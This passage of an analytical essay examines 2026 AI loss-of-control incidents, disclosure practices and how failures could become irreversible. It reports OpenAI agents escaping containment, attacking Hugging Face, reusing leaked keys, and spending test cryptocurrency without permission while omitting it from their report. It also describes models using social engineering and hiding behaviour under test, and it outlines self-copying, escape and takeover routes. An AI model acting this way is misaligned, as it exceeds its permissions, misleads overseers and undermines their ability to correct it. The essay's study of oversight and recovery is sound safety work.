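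The September escape is the best available test of whether OpenAI had learned from July. In July, 12 days passed between the agents' escape and the first containment. In September, according to the lawsuit, whose claims no court has tested, OpenAI noticed within minutes and stopped the run about two hours later. That is a large improvement, even considering that the September escape involved one agent rather than hundreds.

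But the improvement was mostly in detection. OpenAI hadn't prevented the escape, and its systems didn't automatically stop the run after detecting it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this in its headline as a failure of the kill switch. Two hours was short enough for an agent trying to consult a chatbot. Whether two hours would be short enough for a more dangerous agent depends on how fast it could spread or disable the people trying to stop it.

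Incidents continued after September. In October, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The agent that wrote the email-copying scripts is a more troubling example of learning from failure. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a fix for one failure caused another, as happened when engineers tried to protect the Viking lander's battery.

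Some disclosures since July concern older failures. The Medicare break-in and Anthropic's first cases came before the attack on Hugging Face, but companies found or disclosed them later. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. That is an increase of only 8%, even though journalists had become much more interested and companies were running more agents. Judging whether agents are getting safer would require the number of escapes per hour of agent work, which nobody seems to have published.

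### How much outsiders get to know

Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Manifold Security, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, fully explained the root cause in only 24% of cases, and named the exact model and version in 12%.

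The real delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the list ends on 30 October and omits incidents disclosed later. An incident from September, for example, could appear only if someone disclosed it within two months.

At the pace Barak cited, the length of task AI can complete grows fourfold a year, or about 30% in 70 days. A lesson that arrives 70 days late is still useful if the next model is only that much more capable, but it would be nearly useless in a runaway where a new generation appears every few weeks.

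Some incidents may never become public. California says OpenAI told its investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly reported only 27 of them. OpenAI did tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI says that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that California is singling it out.

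Existing reporting rules fit these cases badly. In one, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident was not clearly either. OpenAI then wrote its own disclosure rules. In September it disclosed six more incidents under them, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

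*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make, including whether to cover near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), whether reporting is compulsory, whether the person reporting stays anonymous, and what happens after a report. Aviation's system covers near misses, protects the people who report them, and sends the reports to an organisation that can't punish anyone. AI has no system like this that covers all the major companies.

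In October, the US standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA, an intelligence agency, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and are voluntary, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. Companies can choose to follow them, but the practices don't require any company to report incidents.

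Reports also need enough detail for someone else to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep agents' written reasoning and records of the tools they used, so that investigators can ask for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers study the most serious ones.

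METR's investigators took no payment for their visit to OpenAI apart from free use of its models. They read more than 1,000 unedited records and corrected the common belief that the agents were mainly trying to steal answers. But OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and it set the scope, which excluded its earlier training failures, its own investigation and its planned repairs. As a result, nobody independent checked how well OpenAI had learned. One reader of the report asked for investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

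In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of its kind. This access comes much closer to covering what the investigators could not examine in August, although OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

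Punishing a company for its incidents might lead others to look less carefully for their own. California's case relies partly on OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents. Wijk and colleagues had the same worry and say it influenced how they edited their report. But the public learned of the gap between 80 and 27 only because California investigated. Aviation avoids part of this dilemma by protecting people who report honest mistakes while still letting regulators ground unsafe planes.

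### What counts as a warning shot

OpenAI called the July attack "a warning shot for us and the world". Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Common Dreams that it was a "quintessential" warning shot.

If an event counts as a "warning shot" only when many people take it as evidence of a larger danger, then people notice every warning shot by definition. Suppose AI companies have 100 alarming incidents and the world takes ten of them seriously. Someone who studies only those ten will conclude that society always listens, when it listened only 10% of the time. An optimist who expects warning shots to change people's minds may therefore be saying something true by definition, which doesn't predict how often alarming incidents will change minds.

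OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour on 26 May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The tests continued after the first two occasions, resumed after a partial repair on the third, and ended only after the fourth. By then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. If Hugging Face had kept the agents out, few people outside OpenAI would have heard about the behaviour, and nobody would now list the three earlier occasions as failed warnings.

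A better approach is to choose the events before looking at how people reacted. For example, researchers could count every case in which an agent entered a system it had no permission to use, then check how often the company changed its practices within 30 days. This would separate how informative an event was from how well people responded to it. OpenAI's search through billions of old runs makes such a count more realistic, because it can find cases that nobody reacted to at the time.

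People who notice an event can also disagree about what it warns of. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to words like "rogue" because they make a badly designed reward look like a machine with a will of its own. OpenAI told the models to do well on a hacking test and gave them the tools to hack. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute concludes from the same facts that an AI can attack a company without anyone misusing it.

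Both descriptions seem right. A faulty test explains why the agents started cheating, but not why so many of them carried on after recognising that the attack was outside their task. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can cause what Hubinger's critic called damage comparable to a crime. The critic had given a warning of that level a 90% chance. The incident is much weaker evidence about an AI that waits for a chance to take over, because these agents took large risks for a test score as soon as they could.

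Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog that she wasn't sure people would get another warning this clear before it was too late, according to a Persian-language report on HeadTopics. One reason to share her doubt is that the July agents were unusually easy to read, since they wrote down their plans and discussed them on a shared message board. Developers now train models not to behave this way, which may only hide the problem, as Barak's co-author on the scheming paper warned. If there are fewer known incidents in 2027, companies may have learned to build safer agents, or the agents may have learned to leave less evidence. To tell which, investigators would need evidence that agents can't easily edit, such as reports from outsiders like Hugging Face.

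## What would make an AI failure irreversible

In July 2026, OpenAI removed the agents that had taken over part of its cloud computing system, rebuilt what they had touched and carried on. Its staff eventually cut off the agents' access faster than the agents could regain it, and the tools the staff needed still worked. More generally, a failure stays recoverable as long as people can correct it faster than the damage grows and the tools they need to do so still work.

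One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argues that "oneshotness" obscures a problem from control theory, the engineering of keeping aircraft and other systems on course. A system becomes unrecoverable when it drifts off course faster than its controller can bring it back. In 1940, the Germans advanced faster than France expected, and the French army responded more slowly. With Viking 1, controllers could no longer make any corrections once the antenna moved. On this view, people's chance of a second try depends on how fast the system drifts and how fast they can correct it, and they can try to measure and change both rates.

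### How fast people have to be

Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every τ hours and people contain it after t hours. By then it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/τ)

If containment takes 60 hours, damage that doubles every six hours grows about 1,000-fold, while damage that doubles daily grows less than sixfold.

The formula also gives a deadline for containing a failure, which is τ × log₂(L) hours if people can recover from damage up to L times its initial size. For L = 1,000, the deadline is about 60 hours if the damage doubles every six hours and ten days if it doubles every day. OpenAI took 12 days in July 2026, which would have been too long in either case. It took about two hours in September, which would have met both deadlines, although neither incident grew this steadily.

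Slowing the damage can give a society more time than preparing to absorb it. If damage doubles every six hours, being able to survive ten times as much adds only 20 hours. Lengthening the doubling time to 12 hours would add 60.

Damage can't double forever, because a computer worm runs out of machines to infect and a disease runs out of people. If growth stops while the damage is still survivable, there is no deadline for responding.

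People can also remove a problem while it is still spreading. Imagine that each escaped copy of an AI makes another copy every six hours on average. If defenders delete each copy after five hours on average, the number of copies shrinks. If they take seven hours, the number doubles about every 29 hours. The failure would look much the same on the first day in both cases, so people could learn little from its early severity about whether they would contain it.

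### What counts as losing control

Many people call the failures that worry them most "loss of control", but they disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) compares the main definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions would arguably meet the EU's definition but not the Safety Report's, because the company could easily regain control.

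The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since added a definition close to the European one. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as any situation in which people can't dependably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said people could lose control of an AI that has a goal they didn't intend, is able to pursue it and works in a setting that lets it do so. He said all three conditions were present in the attack on Hugging Face.

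Stix and colleagues suggest grading events instead of drawing one line. They use two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). This gives three grades:

- **Deviation** does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. For the upper limit, they use about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance.
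- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The same incident can therefore count as a loss of control or not, depending on the definition.

| Definition | Does the loss have to be lasting? | Does the July 2026 incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | Yes |
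| UN panel, 2026 | No | Yes, until OpenAI contained the agents |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Yes, or at least very hard to reverse | No |
| Stix and colleagues, strict | Yes | No |

Grading persistence separately from severity is a good idea, but Stix and colleagues didn't manage to measure it separately. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot. They used each scenario's estimated economic cost as its score for both severity and persistence, so the two scores are always equal. Their graph therefore can't show a disaster that kills millions but ends quickly, or a low-cost failure that nobody can ever stop. The 12 scenarios also start at $30 billion, far above the limit for a deviation, the grade that fits the incidents of 2026.

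Defining loss of control to include temporary failures is useful for regulators, who need to act before a permanent one. But it makes "loss of control has already happened" much less alarming than it sounds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* doesn't estimate the chance of severe loss of control. It says only that stopping the July agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. Judging whether they will requires looking at how a failure could become permanent.

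### Copies that people can't switch off

To get beyond its developer's reach, an AI would need a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers the developer doesn't control. It would also need enough computing power to run, and it would have to keep its copies running while people searched for them.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tested five models' ability to obtain resources, copy weights, start new copies and keep them running, using 20 groups of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups. By the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates above 60% for two newer models. But it ran the tests in simplified environments, thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed and had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

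Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are best read as a minimum. Signs of some of these steps have also appeared outside such tests. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, the Hindustan Times reported. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

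Survival is the missing step, since there is no public record of a leading model supporting itself for months outside its developer's control. Such a model needs many specialised chips, and most of these chips are in data centres whose owners watch for unpaid bills and unusual activity. A stored copy does nothing until someone or something runs it. In the best case, people cut off computing power faster than the copies can find more.

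Even if people couldn't remove every copy of an AI, they might be able to live with the rest. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, without doing much harm. But the comparison is limited because Conficker couldn't improve itself or make new plans.

Developers have already published the weights of many models, and they cannot undo the copying that follows. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in one of these models, its developer could not recall the model or shut down other people's copies. So far this has not led to irreversible harm to society.

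### Harm that nobody can recall

Sometimes people can shut down the AI without stopping the harm. If someone used an AI to help make a contagious pathogen and released the pathogen, the disease would keep spreading after every copy of the model was deleted.

An irreversible biological catastrophe would require someone to choose or design a pathogen, produce it and release it, and the disease would then have to spread faster than people could respond. AI already helps with legitimate biology, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns in its preliminary report that AI may let novices misuse biotechnology. But laboratory work takes skill and materials as well as knowledge, and a pathogen that could make recovery impossible would have to be far worse than any that people have survived.

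The doubling formula shows why a vaccine alone might come too late. The G7 countries and vaccine developers have set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If cases double every three days, as they did in many places early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they would double 33 times in 100 days. A single case would grow to more infections than there are people. Masks, isolation and travel limits would have to slow the disease long before the vaccine was ready.

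These measures are also the strongest reason to think recovery is possible. They lengthen the doubling time, and some remote communities might avoid infection altogether. Even if civilisation collapsed, survivors might rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite research that puts the chance of a collapse with no recovery extremely low. That estimate is reassuring about most pandemics, but it assumes that enough people survive and that nothing keeps harming them. An AI that had released the pathogen to get rid of people might also attack the survivors.

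### Power that nobody can take back

Carlsmith says an AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it could kill or disempower roughly all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four types, which differ in how many AI agents are involved and whether they work together.

| Type | What would be enough to overpower people | Carlsmith's view on avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts alone | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
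| Coordination | Several agents agree to act together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Harder still, because stopping agents from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a long period, without an agreement | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each attempt |

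Short-term correlation also leaves people less time to respond than long-term correlation does. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first. If the two escape a few days apart, people may have to deal with both at once. Carlsmith thinks that a war or a natural disaster could give many agents a reason to act at the same moment, and that one agent's attempt could encourage others to join.

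A shared trigger can make it much more likely that agents make more attempts than people can handle. Suppose people can handle up to ten attempts a month, and each of 100 agents has a 2% chance of making one in a given month. If the agents decide independently, the chance of more than ten attempts that month is about one in 180,000. If all 100 react to the same trigger, which has a 2% chance of occurring that month, the chance is one in 50.

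About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence that agents can work together without anyone asking them to. But they gained control of only part of one company's systems and lost it within days. To hold power over society, AI systems would need lasting control of things people can't do without, such as electricity, weapons or food supplies. They would also need to withstand governments and armies trying to take back that control.

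People may give AI systems much of this control themselves. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to widen AI systems' access for economic and strategic reasons, until some have enough that a hidden goal or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. They think it highly unlikely that society would avoid such a threat forever. Like the earlier argument about repeated risks of ruin, this depends on whether people reduce the risk quickly enough. People can also take access away, at least while they can still do without the AI.

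A small group of people could use AI to seize power too. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some failed because they refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders with loyal AI systems would depend much less on human cooperation. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost supporters. An automated army and police force would make a dictatorship less likely to end when the ruler lost supporters, and could go on serving the ruler's successor.

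Recovery is most likely if no person, company or AI gains a decisive advantage. Carlsmith wants people to keep power spread widely and to improve defences along with AI. He also suggests relying more on tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and limiting agents' ability to coordinate. These measures have to be in place beforehand, and people may not know when an AI first gains such an advantage, because it might not use it straight away.

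### When the means of correction stop working

A correction channel can fail before anyone needs it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. A control system may become inadequate as weaknesses build up, before any accident happens. After an accident, investigators often focus on the event that triggered it and overlook the management that let the controls decay.

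Suppose the damage from an AI failure doubles every six hours, and a company's monitoring normally lets it contain a failure within 12 hours, by which time the damage has quadrupled. If the monitoring stops recording and nothing else goes wrong, the fault would be rated negligible in an incident database. But if the next failure goes unnoticed until outsiders complain, and takes 60 hours to contain, the damage will be 256 times larger than it would have been with working monitors.

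AI could weaken the channel at several points. Models that recognise tests may hide what they would do in real use, and the UN panel thinks current oversight can't adequately handle this. Models can also mislead the people who operate the channel. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people to get a result). According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. Managers can also disable the channel themselves, by ignoring alerts or deciding that a shutdown would cost too much.

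The loss would become permanent only if these weaknesses affected every organisation that could step in. That didn't happen in July, because Hugging Face noticed the attack from outside and OpenAI could still rebuild its systems. Recovery is most likely if at least one group can detect and stop a failure without using the systems that have failed.

Regular tests would help show whether this is still true. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends audits that look for decaying controls, and a review whenever someone changes the system. A missed audit is itself a warning sign. This evidence is easier to collect than evidence about rare catastrophes, because people can test an off switch without waiting for a disaster.

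### Dependence without a disaster

People could also lose the ability to correct AI without any event that looks like a catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

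Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own institutions, even if nobody intended it and every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that replaces staff with AI may only be trying to match a competitor's costs. As workers lose bargaining power, they have less money and influence to change the rules. Governments that get their revenue from automated companies depend less on voters' incomes, and each of these changes makes the next one harder to resist.

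*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, AI causes many moderate problems, such as manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even without such a shock, while the economy continues to grow.

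A curve of event sizes can fail to reveal a risk that builds up through incomplete recovery. Suppose a society's capacity to recover starts at 100, and the society can't recover once that capacity falls to 20. Each shock reduces capacity by 5, and people restore 4 before the next one. The 76th shock brings capacity down to 20, although it is no bigger than the first. A record of the first 75 shocks would show no heavy tail, because they were all the same size. If people had restored 5 each time, the society could have withstood the same shocks indefinitely.

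Earlier sections used the tail exponent to estimate how many warnings people would get before a catastrophe. That estimate doesn't apply here, because severity doesn't determine whether this kind of failure is reversible. People would instead have to measure how much of their capacity they restore between shocks, or how well their institutions would manage without AI.

Some evidence suggests that people are becoming more dependent on AI. The UN panel says that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week and that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. In a study the panel describes, mathematics students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but did worse than expected when tested later. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test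 results. So AI can weaken people's skills while their work seems to improve, but developers can make this less likely.

The economic evidence is more mixed. In the United States, employment has fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, relative to others. Studies in Denmark found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Neither result comes close to showing that people are losing control of their institutions, and past machines replaced much human labour while voters gained rights. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those machines still needed people to run them.

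Slow change gives people time to notice and object, which is the best case for recovery. They can still vote, strike, pass laws and refuse to use a product. But a country or company that gives up AI alone may lose business to those that don't. Turning back also gets harder as fewer people remember how to do the work without AI, so a correction that would be easy today could be very hard in 20 years.

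### Which defences would interrupt which failures

Optimists usually mention four ways to recover from an AI failure, none of which covers every case: restoring an earlier version of the software, switching off the computers, using AI for defence and relying on several independent institutions.

| Cause of permanent loss | Restoring earlier software | Switching off computers | Defensive AI | Independent institutions |
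|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies beyond shutdown | Only on systems people still control | Yes, if they can find the copies | Could find copies and repair weak systems | Could act in different countries |
| Released pathogen | No | No | Could speed up detection and vaccines | Yes, through public health measures |
| Decisive power | No, once others hold the power | Only before they control the switch | Yes, unless the defending AI joins in | Yes, until someone captures them |
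| Damaged correction channel | If the backup is older than the damage | If the switch still works | If it doesn't share the fault | Yes, outsiders may notice |
| Slow dependence | No | Possible, but increasingly costly | Little, and it could add to dependence | Yes, while people have influence over them |

Anthropic's plan to rewind a model's training relies mainly on restoring earlier software. This works well when developers find a fault early and it is on machines they own. If they find it after three months, they have to discard three months of work or try to patch the current model, and competition will make patching more attractive.

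In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. India's central bank has proposed that financial companies be able to override or deactivate their models. These rules would shorten response time but do less for detection, and an off switch is of little use if people learn about a failure weeks later. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's abilities.

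Whether people will use an off switch also depends on how much disruption a shutdown would cause. A company can easily stop a research agent, but a hospital whose AI schedules every operation would harm patients by turning it off. If that disruption grows each year, eventually nobody may be willing to use the switch, even if it works perfectly.

Defensive AI has had some success. The UN panel reports that developers of the Firefox browser, who used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, fixed 423 in April 2026 with help from advanced models. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that the ability to find weaknesses can be used to protect systems as well as break into them. His reassurance assumes that attackers and defenders have comparable models. That assumption didn't fully hold in July. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging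 Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on leading American models got in the way.

Carlsmith also argues that if only powerful AI agents can restrain other powerful agents, people's safety depends on the defenders not joining the attackers. Defensive AI would make it harder for one agent to take over, but it would give a group of agents more of the power they would need to do so. Using models from different developers should help if they don't share the same flaws, and so should using simpler defensive tools that can't join an attack.

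Independent institutions are the only defence in the table that could help in every case, but they are the slowest. Courts, regulators and parliaments often take months to act, so they can't contain a failure that doubles every six hours. They are better suited to slow dependence on AI, where people have years to respond, and to checking that faster defences work. They also have to stay independent. If a regulator, the company it inspects and the newspaper that reports on both all rely on the same model, one fault could mislead all three. A regulator could reduce that risk by having some staff do inspections without AI, often enough to keep the skill.
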